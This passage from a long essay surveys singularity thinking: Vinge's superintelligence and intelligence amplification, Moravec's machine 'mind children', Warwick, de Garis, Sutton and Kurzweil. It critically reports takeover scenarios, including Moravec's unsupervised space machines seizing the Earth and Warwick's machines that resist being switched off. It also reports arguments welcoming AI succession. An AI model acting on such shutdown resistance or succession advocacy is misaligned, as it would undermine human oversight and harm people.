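Human scientists could hope to check the work of a weakly superhuman scientist, because they could have reached the same conclusions with more time, but they might have no hope of checking the work of a strongly superhuman one. Vinge thought that most speculation about superintelligence was about the weak kind, and that the strong kind was the better guide to what the world would be like after the singularity.

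Vinge's example of the dog shows a gap between dogs and humans but does not establish a similar gap between humans and a greater intelligence. Several of his critics denied that such a gap exists.

### Extinction and what might be worse

Vinge wrote that the new era could be "pretty bad". Physical extinction was one possibility, but he suspected it might not be the most frightening.

A world of superhuman minds would still have plenty of work for minds of roughly human ability, such as in autonomous machines or in the lower functions of larger minds. Some of these minds might only process signals, and would be more like whales than people. Others might be very like people, but with a single-minded dedication that would have put them in a mental hospital in 1993. Even if none of them were flesh-and-blood humans, they might be the closest thing to humans left in the world.

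In most displacement narratives, the harm is that humans die or lose power. In this one, human-like minds survive but are used as equipment. Vinge suggested this might be the worst outcome, although anyone who counts the survival of such minds as a success would have to consider it a partial success.

Vinge contrasted this with a principle he remembered hearing from Good in the 1960s, though he could not find the source. Under this "Meta-Golden Rule", each being should treat its inferiors as it would wish its superiors to treat it. Vinge called the idea wonderful and paradoxical, and said most of his friends did not believe in it because it is so hard to say what the stronger party gains. One possible answer is that a powerful mind can rarely be sure that a stronger one will not appear.

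### Intelligence amplification

The second half of the paper is more hopeful than the abstract. In it, Vinge observed that people who talk about creating superhuman beings usually imagine an AI project, and he proposed intelligence amplification as an alternative. He thought it was already happening, mostly unnoticed, whenever people gained better ways to access or share information. He wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any existing written intelligence test.

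He also thought it very likely that this route was much easier than AI alone. Humans already have working minds, so engineers could build on those instead of first finding out what a mind is and then making one from nothing. The projects he suggested were mostly modest:

- Chess tournaments could admit teams of a human and a computer, to find out whether the pair could beat either alone.
- Artists could work with graphics programs as partners and not only use them to save labour.
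- Groups could use local networks to make a team more effective than its members.
- Researchers could connect computers to nerves. He thought that even 100 bits a second would help stroke patients who could otherwise communicate only through menus.

Of everything on his list, he thought the internet was advancing fastest and might bring about the singularity before anything else did.

Vinge had hoped this discussion would reveal a clearly safer path, and he admitted that it had not. One of his informal reviewers warned that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", much as Butler had supposed that the rich would own more limbs than the poor. Vinge already worried that a mind built from scratch might be gentler than an amplified human one, a concern he later attributed to his friend Gannis. He was sure only that intelligence amplification deserved attention and might give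 people more options.

### Living for ever

The paper that announced the end of the human era also contains a transition narrative. Vinge asked what people should want if they could have the singularity as they liked. He answered that humans should become their own successors, so that the memory of their origins would temper any injustice. Those who chose to stay as they were would be treated kindly, perhaps even given the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves. Progress would continue, and people could live for as long as they could make the universe last.

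Vinge argued that a mind whose capacity never grows cannot live for ever in any worthwhile sense, because after a few thousand years it would be "more like a repeating tape loop than a person". A mind must therefore grow to go on living, but once it has grown enough, it may have little fellow-feeling for the person it started as, even if it contains everything that person was.

Kevin Kelly, the executive editor of *Wired*, pressed him on this in a 1995 interview, *Singular Visionary*. Vinge said that his dream was "to be a whole lot smarter and live forever", but that a being a billion times greater than himself would resemble him about as much as he resembled his own zygote, which was beginning to sound like death. Kelly answered that it sounded like birth. "Yeah, but it's the end of Kevin Kelly", said Vinge, and he asked Kelly to imagine his essence as a thimble of indigo dye. The dye would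 colour a bath and leave a trace of blue in a swimming pool, but it would be lost in the Atlantic.

Both halves of the objection are open to dispute. A mind that forgets would not notice the loop, and people happily reread books they have half forgotten. Whether a mind survives growth depends on whether survival requires resemblance or only continuity. An adult may have little in common with the child she was at three, yet nobody mourns the child, because each year led into the next. If continuity is enough, the being at the end of time is still Kelly. But a strict reading of pattern identity suggests that survival requires a lasting pattern. In that case, growth threatens survival more than any change of material does, because growth alters the pattern.

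Vinge supported life extension and doubted only that immortality would give people what they expect from it. In his 1998 replies, he said he could imagine living a thousand years, or even ten thousand. To live a million, he would have to become something much greater, and he added, "I don't object!"

### Beyond good and evil

In both the future that most frightened Vinge and the one that attracted him, minds can copy and merge parts of themselves, and a self can grow or shrink to suit the problem. He therefore declined to say which description was right. He wrote that the new era is "simply too different to fit into the classical frame of good ...", because that frame is based on the idea of isolated, unchanging minds joined by narrow channels such as speech.

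Rules against theft require an owner and a thief, and fairness requires separate people to share things between. If two minds merge and later separate, it is unclear who did what or who owes whom. Vinge expected some kind of ethics to survive, perhaps with rules that distinguish self from other by the bandwidth of the connection between them.

However, the verdict applies to fewer cases than it seems to. Most of the people living when the singularity arrives would still be isolated minds that communicate by talking, so the classical frame would still fit if machines killed them or a small elite ruled them. Vinge's argument may apply to life among the merged minds, but it gives no reason to suspend judgement on how those minds treat everyone else.

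In a 1996 essay, which he attached to his replies to critics two years later, Vinge suggested that post-human minds might treat humans mildly. He thought people feared the post-human era because they reasoned from how humans treat animals, and he proposed bacteria and business corporations as better models. Bacteria exchange genes across a wide range of types, so the losers of a contest often contribute to later solutions. When a company fails, few of its people die and its knowledge can survive elsewhere. Vinge thought networked minds might compete in the same way, and that theirs "need not be a cruel world". But the comparison describes competition among networked minds, and it is not clear that humans without a connection would take part.

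### Would the future be unknowable?

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people, including Good, to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to each before an open discussion by email. Hanson explained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the singularity ranged too widely for anyone to examine a single claim properly.

Vinge's claim that things are "completely unknowable" after the singularity, as he put it to Kelly, drew the most criticism. Hanson objected to the comparison between humans facing superhumans and goldfish facing humans. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of abstract thought. Humans can think abstractly and have a general language, so someone could explain even a very strange mind to them, at least in outline. If he is right, Vinge's dog analogy is a poor guide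 to superhuman minds, because the step from dog to human was the gain of general thought, which humans already have.

Nick Bostrom objected that if people could know nothing about the world after the singularity, they would have no reason to prefer one way of reaching it to another. He thought they could predict a good deal, because a superintelligence would probably have the values that its makers gave it, unless they made a serious mistake. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that prediction requires only that some futures be more likely than others, and that physics already rules some out, since even a very clever mind is unlikely to send signals faster than light.

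In the email discussion that continued the argument (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), the programmer Hal Finney added the example of a butterfly. It knows nothing of human society, but it avoids large animals, which helps it when a person approaches with a net. People might likewise predict the few things about superhumans that matter most to their own safety.

Vinge partly conceded and restated his position as two claims: that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for some years, and that the progress it brought would be "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He still leaned intuitively towards the stronger version, but had come to find a more level-headed picture plausible too, in which a superhuman might have a conscious self no deeper than a human's, with an extraordinary intuition working beneath it. He also agreed that people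 should speculate about such minds, and said that in a slow transition doing so would be "a matter of life and death".

In a later post, *Singularity* (Hanson, 1998), Hanson said this had mostly satisfied him that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally. The concession also matters to the other narratives of the singularity, because if nobody could know anything about what comes after it, promises of immortality and warnings of extinction would be equally baseless. Under the milder claim, people can still make both predictions, but with less confidence.

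Nielsen also questioned whether the human era would end. He argued that humans and bacteria both have good claims to be the dominant species on Earth because their interests mostly differ, and that superintelligent machines might likewise leave alone the parts of life that people care about. Vinge found this plausible and wrote that superhumans might prefer the surface of a neutron star, though second-rate and third-rate ones might still be stuck in our neighbourhood.

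### Would the change be sudden?

The philosopher Max More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that even a superintelligence would have to run experiments and wait for the results. To change the world, it would also need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, most of them much slower than itself. He could imagine improvements in intelligence taking years, decades or even centuries. That would be rapid by historical standards, but the old rules would still apply.

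In his exchange with Finney and colleagues, Hanson estimated that the economy might double about every two years if computers came to do most of the world's thinking and their total power kept growing at its existing rate. That growth would be astonishing, but the world would still look much the same after a month or two, the interval Vinge had mentioned in 1993.

Vinge still thought the change would probably be very fast, though he hoped for a slow one. In September 1998 he ranked the possibilities, joking that it was foolish to bet. His first was a very hard takeoff arising from large numbers of small connected computers. His second was that no singularity would happen, because programmers would never learn to manage the complexity of their software. Intelligence amplification tied for third with the gradual growth of a superorganism made of people and machines.

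Ten years later, in an essay for *IEEE Spectrum* that Gizmodo quotes, Vinge gave two reasons to take a hard takeoff seriously. One was the speed of malicious software such as the Slammer worm, which spread across the internet in minutes in 2003. The other was the rise of humans, who changed things far faster than other animals could. Both are weak evidence for a change within hours. A worm copies a finished program onto machines that already exist, which is much easier than inventing something. The rise of humans was quick by the standards of evolution, but it took many thousands of years.

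Hanson complained afterwards that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that Vinge would not defend his dramatic views on timing, which were not part of the concept. This is a little harsh, since Vinge had offered reasons, but they were mostly analogies, and his least specific claim held up best in the discussion.

### If no singularity comes

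Vinge still regarded the singularity as the most likely outcome short of catastrophe, but in his 2007 lecture *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* he supposed that programmers never work out how to write the necessary software. Large automation projects fail more and more spectacularly, buyers lose interest in faster chips that nobody can use properly, and hardware progress stops even though it has reached no physical limit. Vinge called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams" and imagined ageing enthusiasts in 2040 wandering round their old people's homes, asking where the singularity is.

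He had sketched the mechanism in 1998 as "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", though he did not claim it was true. Under this law, the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power, so each tenfold increase in hardware adds the same amount to what software can do. Exponential progress in chips would then produce only steady progress in programs.

The lecture described three long-term futures in which humans stay in charge. In one, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War returns and may destroy civilisation in an afternoon. In another, the population falls gently, everyone becomes prosperous and a golden age lasts for thousands of years. In the third, which Vinge called the Wheel of Time, disasters repeatedly bring down civilisation and it recovers. He found this much more plausible than the golden age and warned that the worst disaster could kill everyone.

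Vinge had two suggestions for improving the odds. The first was to build self-sufficient settlements away from Earth so that no single disaster could end humanity, though launch costs of $5,000 to $10,000 a kilogram would first have to fall at least tenfold. The second was life extension. Someone who expects to be alive in 500 years has a personal interest in how things turn out, and healthy, very old people would bring a breadth of experience that no society has had. Vinge answered the common objection that the old would deaden society by saying that nobody knows what "young old people" would be like.

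The lecture makes it hard to call Vinge simply a pessimist. He expected the singularity to end the human era, but he did not think the human era was safe without it. His 1983 remark about nuclear war reflects a similar thought, as does Good's claim that human survival depended on building the machine early.

### The window in late 2026

In a 1993 abstract, Vinge predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, which meant by March 2023. He also gave a range of dates that extends to the end of 2030. When friends asked whether events were on schedule, Vinge (2010) stood by that range.

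Some of the signs Vinge listed have appeared. He wrote in 1993 that if no singularity was coming, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s. Processor clock speeds did stall around then, but manufacturers kept adding parallel processors, and the computing power available for AI kept growing. In 1998 he proposed a better test. If engineers continued to write large systems line by line, he would bet against a singularity. If they turned to unpredictable, biological methods, the singularity was more likely, and within ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described in animal terms. Neural networks, which learn from examples, began winning major image-recognition contests in 2012, and today's leading AI systems are very large neural networks. This was a good forecast, although the method's success does not prove that it leads to superhuman minds.

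Vinge expected automation to take over "higher and higher level jobs". AI systems now write computer programs and draft reports, which is higher-level work than the drudgery he said design software handled in 1993. But in his replies to Hanson's contributors, he set a stricter standard of true and persistent technological unemployment, rather than jobs moving from one sector to another. A program that does part of a lawyer's work does not meet that standard if the lawyer stays busy with the rest or finds another job.

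Surprise among researchers is harder to use as a sign, because nobody can check for it before the singularity happens. Vinge imagined the builders of the first superhuman machine protesting that all their earlier models had been "catatonic" and that they had only been adjusting some parameters. He also predicted that the idea of the singularity would become commonplace as the event approached, but that the event might still come as a great surprise. The idea has become commonplace, now that Altman and Clark have both announced that the singularity is here.

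Both announcements look premature by Vinge's definition. In 2007 he required creatures that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension", whereas Clark described a general speeding up of science. Science can speed up a great deal while people remain better than machines at some kinds of thinking, and in that case the human era, in Vinge's sense, would not have ended.

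## Hans Moravec: replacement by machines as a welcome inheritance

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected machines to end the human era, as Vinge did, and he looked forward to it. His *Mind Children* (1988) describes a "postbiological" future in which he expected the human race to be "swept away by the tide of cultural change, usurped by its own artificial progeny". He denied that this meant oblivion and saw it as something like children growing up.

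### The genetic takeover

Moravec took the phrase "genetic takeover" from the chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith, who used it as the title of a 1982 book on the origin of life. Cairns-Smith proposed that the first organisms stored their hereditary information in mineral crystals such as clay. Organic molecules began as useful additions to these organisms and eventually managed without the clay. According to Tyler, in *Memetic Takeover*, Moravec was the first to suggest that human culture would do the same to DNA. He made the argument in his book and in a separate chapter, *Human Culture* (Moravec, 1989). It has five steps:

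1. Genes determined almost everything about early organisms. In an article adapted from the book, *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), he put the information in human DNA at about a billion bits, which evolution had taken at least three billion years to find.
2. Some animals evolved nervous systems that could learn, and later ones could teach each other by example and then by language. Humans therefore have a second form of heredity, culture, which can change without waiting for new bodies.
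3. Culture outgrew the genes. Printing sped it up, and people came to store much of it outside their heads, in libraries and computers.
4. Machines do more and more of the work of maintaining and extending culture, though they still need people.
5. Machines learn to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help. Culture then passes directly from one generation of machines to the next, and human DNA is "out of a job".

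Butler had made a similar argument about machines that help make other machines, but he saw them as a rival species. In Moravec's version the winner is culture, which people already carry and regard as their own, so he can describe the loss of humanity as culture passing from people to machines.

Some evolutionary theorists doubt that culture can escape from genes, but their objection does not apply to the fifth step. Charles Lumsden and E. O. Wilson argued in 1981 that natural selection keeps culture on a leash. If a custom leads people to have fewer surviving children, those who resist it leave more descendants, and the custom becomes less common. This constraint applies only while culture needs human brains. A machine that can build another machine and copy all its knowledge into it does not need human descendants.

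Culture could also come to dominate without discarding people. The University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes* describes researchers' suggestion that our distant descendants may be "superorganisms", whole societies that evolve mainly through culture but still have humans as members. The researchers warn against treating cultural evolution as progress or as inevitable, whereas Moravec tended to treat it as both.

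### From retirement to extinction

The takeover makes humans unnecessary but does not by itself remove them, and Moravec gave more than one account of what would happen next. In *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991), machines expand into the solar system and leave the Earth as a nature preserve, which they subsidise from space.

Four years later he gave a harsher account to Charles Platt, the writer whose complaint about AI enthusiasts had led Vinge to give dates. In Platt's *Wired* profile, *Superhumanism*, Moravec predicted that by about 2040 robots would do every job better than people. Governments would tax the robot-run companies and give everyone a pension. In an earlier conversation, Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he had explained that the state would make the transition by lowering the retirement age in stages until it reached birth. He admitted that this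 was socialist redistribution and went against his "free-market reflexes", but saw no point in paying people to work harder when they could not match the machines.

Companies would meanwhile move factories and laboratories into space, where they would have minerals and sunlight and would not be regulated. Laws written into the robots' programs would restrain them until some company went bankrupt and left its research division running without supervision. Moravec called the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". These machines would multiply, compete and turn all the matter within reach into better brains, and eventually they would want the Earth. He did not think humanity would last long after that, though he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless".

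Platt objected that Moravec was proposing a second set of rules to deal with robots that broke the first. Moravec agreed that the system was unstable and said that designing the machines and their laws would be the most important thing humanity ever did. He also compared people like himself to mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder. The two remarks are hard to reconcile, because if good laws can keep the machines tame, the outcome is not fixed, and anyone who wants humans to survive has a reason to work on the laws.

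### Scaling up from the retina

The fifth step of the takeover requires machines about as capable as people, so Moravec estimated how much computing power that would take. He used the retina to work out how many computer instructions would match the work of a given amount of nerve tissue. Scientists understood the retina better than any other major part of the human nervous system, and engineers had already written programs that did roughly the same work.

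The optic nerve has about a million fibres. Each reports about ten times a second whether its patch of the image contains a feature such as an edge or a movement. A vision program needs at least 100 instructions to produce one such report, so matching the retina takes

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second

The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times its volume, because retinal neurons are unusually small. Moravec chose a factor between the two, 10,000:

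1 billion × 10,000 = 10 trillion instructions per second

The choice of factor is the weakest part of the calculation. Scaling by neurons alone would give 1 trillion, and scaling by volume 100 trillion. Moravec adopted the higher figure ten years later in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998). He supported it with Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He estimated that Deep Blue's chess chips did the work of 3 trillion instructions a second, a thirtieth of his new figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This adds little support, because he had no independent measurement of how much of their brainpower people can apply to chess.

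Moravec found that the cost of computing had fallen a thousandfold every twenty years, so an error of a factor of ten in his estimate of the computing power needed would move the predicted date by less than seven years. His figure of 10 trillion was about a million times the power of a typical desk computer in the late 1980s. At that rate of improvement, computers would close the gap in forty years, or by about 2028. In *Mind Children*, he forecast that a $10 million supercomputer would reach this power before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would reach it by 2030. Rasmus repeated the 2030 date in a review also called *Mind Children*.

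Both forecasts came true early. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), he reported that several supercomputers had passed 10 trillion operations a second by the early 2000s. Virginia Tech had built one from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. In 2017 the chip company Nvidia began selling a graphics card, the GTX 1080 Ti, for $699, with a peak speed of about 11 trillion operations a second. Its RTX 5090, released in 2025 at $1,999, has a peak of about 100 trillion, Moravec's revised figure. These cards must be installed in a computer and reach their peak only when many calculations run in parallel, but the kind of image processing the retina does can be run that way.

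Moravec's estimate may still be too low. A commentary at Serendip Studio, a science education website, argues that the brain is a network of about a trillion neurons working in parallel, each handling perhaps a million instructions a second. The product of those numbers is 10,000 times Moravec's 1998 figure, though the commentary gives a total a million times larger still, apparently because of a unit error. Both numbers also look too high, since Moravec counted 100 billion neurons, each producing up to about 1,000 pulses a second.

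He conceded, though, that his estimate allows each neuron only 1,000 instructions a second, probably too few to simulate it. He assumed instead that efficient programs would do the work of groups of about a thousand neurons. A successor species could run on such programs, but uploading a particular person might take far more computing power, because the details the programs leave out could be what makes that person who they are.

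### What the hardware did not bring

Passing 10 trillion operations a second did not produce a humanlike machine in 2004 or 2017, so raw power was not enough. Moravec had not claimed that it was; he expected people to reserve scarce supercomputers for scientific calculation and thought AI would have to wait for cheap hardware. But the forecast that came true is the less interesting one, about when computers would be fast enough to think like people if someone knew how to program them.

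His predicted date for humanlike performance also moved later. In the 1970s he thought a crash programme might achieve it in about ten years. In 1988 he expected it within forty years, and in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (Moravec, 1998), he expected it within another forty, though on cheaper machines. He remembered the 1988 target as a $10,000 computer, ten times the price given in *Mind Children*.

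In the same preface he admitted one big failure. He had hoped for useful household robots, but the first companies to sell mobile robots found few customers. He moved his forecast to 2005 for small robot vacuum cleaners and to 2010 for multipurpose "universal" robots. iRobot began selling its Roomba vacuum cleaner in 2002, but universal robots had not arrived by 2010.

Moravec was better at explaining this difficulty than at predicting how long it would last. In 1991 he pointed out that computers could play chess at grandmaster level, while robots could barely find and move the pieces. He concluded that reasoning is easier than seeing and moving, abilities that evolution has refined in animals over hundreds of millions of years. AI systems now write software and prove theorems, while general-purpose household robots remain rare, much as his explanation would suggest.

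### Machines as heirs

Moravec welcomed the machines mainly because he saw them as our descendants. People inherit DNA from their parents and culture from everyone around them, and he judged that the culture contains far more information. A robot that learns human skills and shares human goals would inherit that culture, so he called such machines "the children of our minds". When Platt spoke of our demise, Moravec replied that robots would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents.

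Moravec gave two further reasons. Death destroys most of what a mind has learned, even when the person's genes survive in relatives. A species confined to one planet will also eventually meet a disaster it cannot handle, perhaps a comet or an unstable sun, but machines could survive it.

The abstract of Moravec's 1991 essay lets the reader decide whether humanity would have produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself into something new. Butler had faced the same choice between seeing a machine as a creature or as a limb. Moravec also offered individuals a way to join the machines by uploading, which depends on pattern identity. But the inheritance argument would apply even if no living person were ever uploaded.

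Many readers were appalled. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum called *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and the mathematician Roger Penrose twice used the word "horrific" in an essay on Moravec's ideas. Vinge said that Moravec put the other technological optimists to shame, and quickly added that he meant it as praise.

### Would anyone be there to inherit?

If the machines felt nothing, human culture would survive in libraries that nobody would enjoy. Moravec expected machines to become conscious as a by-product of dealing with people. A household robot needs a model of its owner's moods to predict what will please him. If it applies that model to its own behaviour, it will describe itself as loving or afraid. He told Blair that this mixture of models gives "something very close to human consciousness".

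But a robot could give such descriptions whether or not it felt anything. Leithauser (1989), in *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review for *The New Yorker*, pointed out that Moravec passed over this problem. Moravec had introduced "pleasure" and "pain" in quotation marks as names for two kinds of signal in a robot's software, then dropped the quotation marks and treated the words as if they meant the same for robots as for people. Leithauser thought most experts would probably agree with Moravec that a mind is a kind of machine, but that Moravec was unwise not to argue for it.

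A defender of Moravec can point out that people also judge one another's consciousness by behaviour, but people share a biology and nobody designed them to make a good impression. Moravec expected companies to sell, as an upgrade, robots that claim to be conscious. Such a claim is poor evidence of consciousness because it helps sell the robot.

Moravec had a better argument from his school days. Suppose someone replaces a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that work the same way. It is hard to say when the person would stop being human, which suggests that the material does not matter. But the argument covers, at most, machines that work like a brain. The successors Moravec imagined were robots that engineers would build up from simple abilities and that would then redesign themselves, so they might work quite differently.

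### Would they keep what people value?

Platt summarised Moravec's view that machines would grow from our initial programming as a child grows from its parents' DNA, and so should retain many of our priorities. Moravec's own account of machines competing unsupervised in space gives a reason to doubt this, because those best at gaining matter and energy would spread, whatever their makers wanted. A robot that spent part of its resources on music or on looking after humans would be at a disadvantage unless these activities helped it compete. Moravec also wrote that any mind hoping for immortality must be ready to adapt constantly from the inside, which applies to its values as much as to its skills.

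Moravec thought the machines would remain interested in us for the same reason we are interested in the origin of life. That comparison is not very reassuring, since biologists who study ancient microbes do not feel obliged to take care of them. He also hoped the machines might use their computing power to recreate past humans in simulations, an idea that Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, later compared with religious promises of resurrection.

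Leithauser worried that even kind machines could lose much of what human art means to us. A lot of this art depends on a shared helplessness in the face of death, and he doubted that beings who never die could appreciate *Hamlet* or *Gilgamesh* as people do, even if they stored every line.

The best reply to these worries is that human values also change over generations. Few Europeans of the year 1200 would have approved of their descendants' religion or family life, yet hardly anyone today thinks it would have been better if those descendants had never been born. This weakens the demand that successors share our values exactly. But people in 1200 loved their children and feared pain, as people do now, and machines might not have even that much in common with us.

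### Who agreed to it?

When Platt asked about people who did not want this future, Moravec said, "they'll get used to it!" He then answered more carefully that the market would offer each step as a choice. People would buy a robot to clean the house, then one that learns, then one that seems to understand them, and finally one intelligent enough to explain why something they want to do is a mistake.

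Someone who buys a cleaning robot has not agreed to human extinction, which would also kill the neighbour who refused to buy one. The later choices are less free than the first, because customers would make them on the advice of machines that companies had designed to be loved.

Defenders can reply that no generation has ever asked permission to replace the one before it. This is true, but children normally let their parents live out their lives. The comparison would fit a gradual handover in which people freely had fewer biological children and the last humans died old, but not the "swift" takeover that Moravec described to Platt.

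### Warwick and de Garis

Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, made a similar forecast in *March of the Machines* (1997) but feared the result, thinking humans might soon be "merely an insignificant historical dot". Companies automate to save money, and armies give their weapons more independence because their enemies do the same. Even if no machine starts with a wish to rule, if some modify themselves in ways that make them resist being switched off, those will stay on and a "will to survive" will spread.

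John Durant, reviewing the book for the *New Statesman*, thought Warwick attributed too much to machines, as when he suggested that Deep Blue had deliberately let Kasparov win their 1996 match. Durant also asked why someone who believed in a coming takeover kept doing cybernetics research. Two Russian reviewers, V. I. Medvedev and A. A. Aldasheva, took Butler's other view and described machines as artificial human organs. They added that people could use obedient machines to fight rebellious ones. That would work only if the obedient machines were as capable as the rebellious ones and did not join them.

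In its blurb, the publisher promised robots with the brainpower of cats within five years. Nobody built them, but this does not affect Warwick's argument about selection. Warwick himself responded by trying to join the machines. In 2002 surgeons connected an array of electrodes to a nerve in his arm, and he used the signals to control a robotic hand.

In *The Artilect War* (2005), Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who tried to build artificial brains from evolving electronic circuits, predicted a conflict late in this century over whether to build godlike machines, which he called artilects. "Cosmists" would want to build them, believing they were creating something far greater than humanity, while "Terrans" would try to stop the Cosmists in order to prevent human extinction. Neither side could easily compromise, and the Terrans would have to strike before the machines were finished.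 De Garis thought the weapons of that time might kill billions of people. He sided with the Cosmists, though with misgivings.

Warwick and Moravec therefore disagreed mainly about whether replacing humans would be a loss. De Garis shared much of Moravec's enthusiasm but disagreed with him about how people would behave. Moravec expected people to accept intelligent machines one purchase at a time, in which case the Terrans might never recognise a common danger and organise. If de Garis is right, Moravec badly underestimated how many people would refuse them.

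### Present-day advocates of succession

Moravec's phrase "mind children" is in use again in Silicon Valley. *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026), a report in *The Guardian* on 31 May, began with a dinner party for people who work in AI. The host reportedly told his guests that they were the last generation who would need to think about having biological children, because people could upload their minds instead. The story comes from a guest's paraphrase, so it is weak evidence of how common the view is. It also merges two ideas that Moravec kept apart, since uploading would preserve people who already exist and his mind children were new beings.

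Robin Hanson, who organised the 1998 debate on Vinge's singularity, has generalised the inheritance argument. In *The Age of Em* (2016) he described an economy of uploaded minds in which ordinary humans are retired and live on their investments, much like Moravec's pensioners. In later essays he has called AIs our mind children and argued that our biological descendants would also differ greatly from us. He thinks that someone who fears AIs only because they would be so different favours one kind of descendant over another. His argument reveals an inconsistency, but a critic could resolve it by also worrying more about human descendants. The speed of change matters too, because slow change gives each generation a chance to argue with the next.

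The best-known current advocate is Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. In a conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a four-part argument that succession is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
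2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four points, but the last is open to question. The cleverest humans seldom rule other humans, even though humans dominate other animals. At a discussion reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, the AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas agreed with Sutton that technology resembles an ecology, but thought this was hard to reconcile with equating intelligence with dominance. Many species coexist in an ecology, and the most intelligent do not drive out all the others.

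Sutton concluded that power would pass either to AI or to AI-augmented humans, so even if all four steps of his argument are correct, we cannot tell from them whether to expect a displacement narrative or a transition narrative.

Sutton is more confident about the value of the change than about its form. In a February 2026 talk, *The future of AI* (Sutton, 2026), he called AI the inevitable next step in the development of the universe and urged people to embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* quotes him calling the creation of superintelligent agents an "unalloyed good" that would take several decades. He was more guarded with Patel, acknowledging that succession could turn out badly. According to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear*, he had earlier estimated a one in four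 chance of something like human-level general AI by 2030 and a one in two chance by 2040.

Sutton's reason for pride is that the universe is moving from replication to design. People can have children without understanding how a child's mind works, but he expects designers to understand the minds they build and so be able to improve them. Existing AI systems fit this description poorly, because engineers often cannot explain how a trained neural network reaches its answers. Sutton also expects future AI to learn mainly from its own experience, which would leave designers even less of its mind to specify.

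Sutton told Patel that we can choose to regard the machines as offspring and celebrate them, or as strangers and be horrified. Patel answered that kinship does not settle the matter, because the Nazis were human and nobody would want to hand them the future. When Sutton said he was open to change because the current state of the world is "pretty bad", Patel replied that a Russian unhappy with the tsar should still have asked what kind of change the Bolsheviks had in mind.

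Patel suggested that we should treat AI as good parents treat children, teaching it to be honest and to refuse harmful requests without planning its whole career. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values. Patel thought not, but saw no reason why that should stop anyone from giving a child a good education. Sutton added that change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people". Moravec had also hoped for this, and trusted the market to make each step a choice. But if the succession is inevitable, it will also happen to people who refuse it.

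## Ray Kurzweil: accelerating progress and the merger of humans with machines

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor known for early reading machines and speech-recognition software, agrees with Moravec that machines will overtake the human brain within decades. He thinks people will have merged with machines by then, so he does not expect machines to replace humanity.

Kurzweil developed this view over several books. *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) ended with the prospect of machines more intelligent than people, and Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, recalled that he had found it difficult to see beyond that point when he wrote the book. He tried to look further in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). *Kurzweil's law* (2001), a press item, cites his forecast that computers with sophisticated emotions would demand civil rights, and the book's timeline ends in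 2099, when he expected no clear distinction between humans and computers. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he adopted Vinge's term "singularity", dated the event to 2045 and described it as a merger of people with their technology. Kurzweil (2020), in *celebrating*, a web page for the book's fifteenth anniversary, reported sales of 255,000 copies and announced a sequel for 2022. The sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer: When We Merge with AI*, came out in June 2024 and kept the date of 2045.

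### What changed from Vinge

Vinge defined the singularity by the arrival of superhuman intelligence and expected rapid change to follow. Kurzweil also expected superhuman intelligence, but he defined the singularity by the change itself, which would be fast and deep enough to represent "a rupture in the fabric of human history".

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster. One year would be like a millennium to them. They would use the time to make themselves more intelligent, and once they thought a million times faster, they would fit a century of progress into an hour. This is close to Good's intelligence explosion, except that Kurzweil's designers are people whose brains have become mostly nonbiological, rather than machines.

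Kurzweil is more hopeful than Vinge but gives a later date for the singularity. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived after 2030.

Kurzweil differs from Vinge most obviously in tone. Vinge announced the end of the human era, while Kurzweil wrote that our civilisation "will remain human", in many ways more so than it is today, although our understanding of the word would move beyond its biological origins. Much of his optimism depends on that change of meaning. Suppose that a person's implants match the capacity of her brain in one year and double in power every year after that. Ten years later her biological brain supplies about a thousandth of the total, and after twenty years about a millionth. Anyone who thinks the biological part makes her human will regard this as the replacement of humans that Moravec described, spread over two decades.

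Kurzweil would answer that she never stopped being herself, since each step was small and the machinery derives from biological design. The first reason relies on pattern identity. The second repeats Moravec's inheritance argument and has the same weakness, because a design can derive from the human brain and still lose most of what humans care about.

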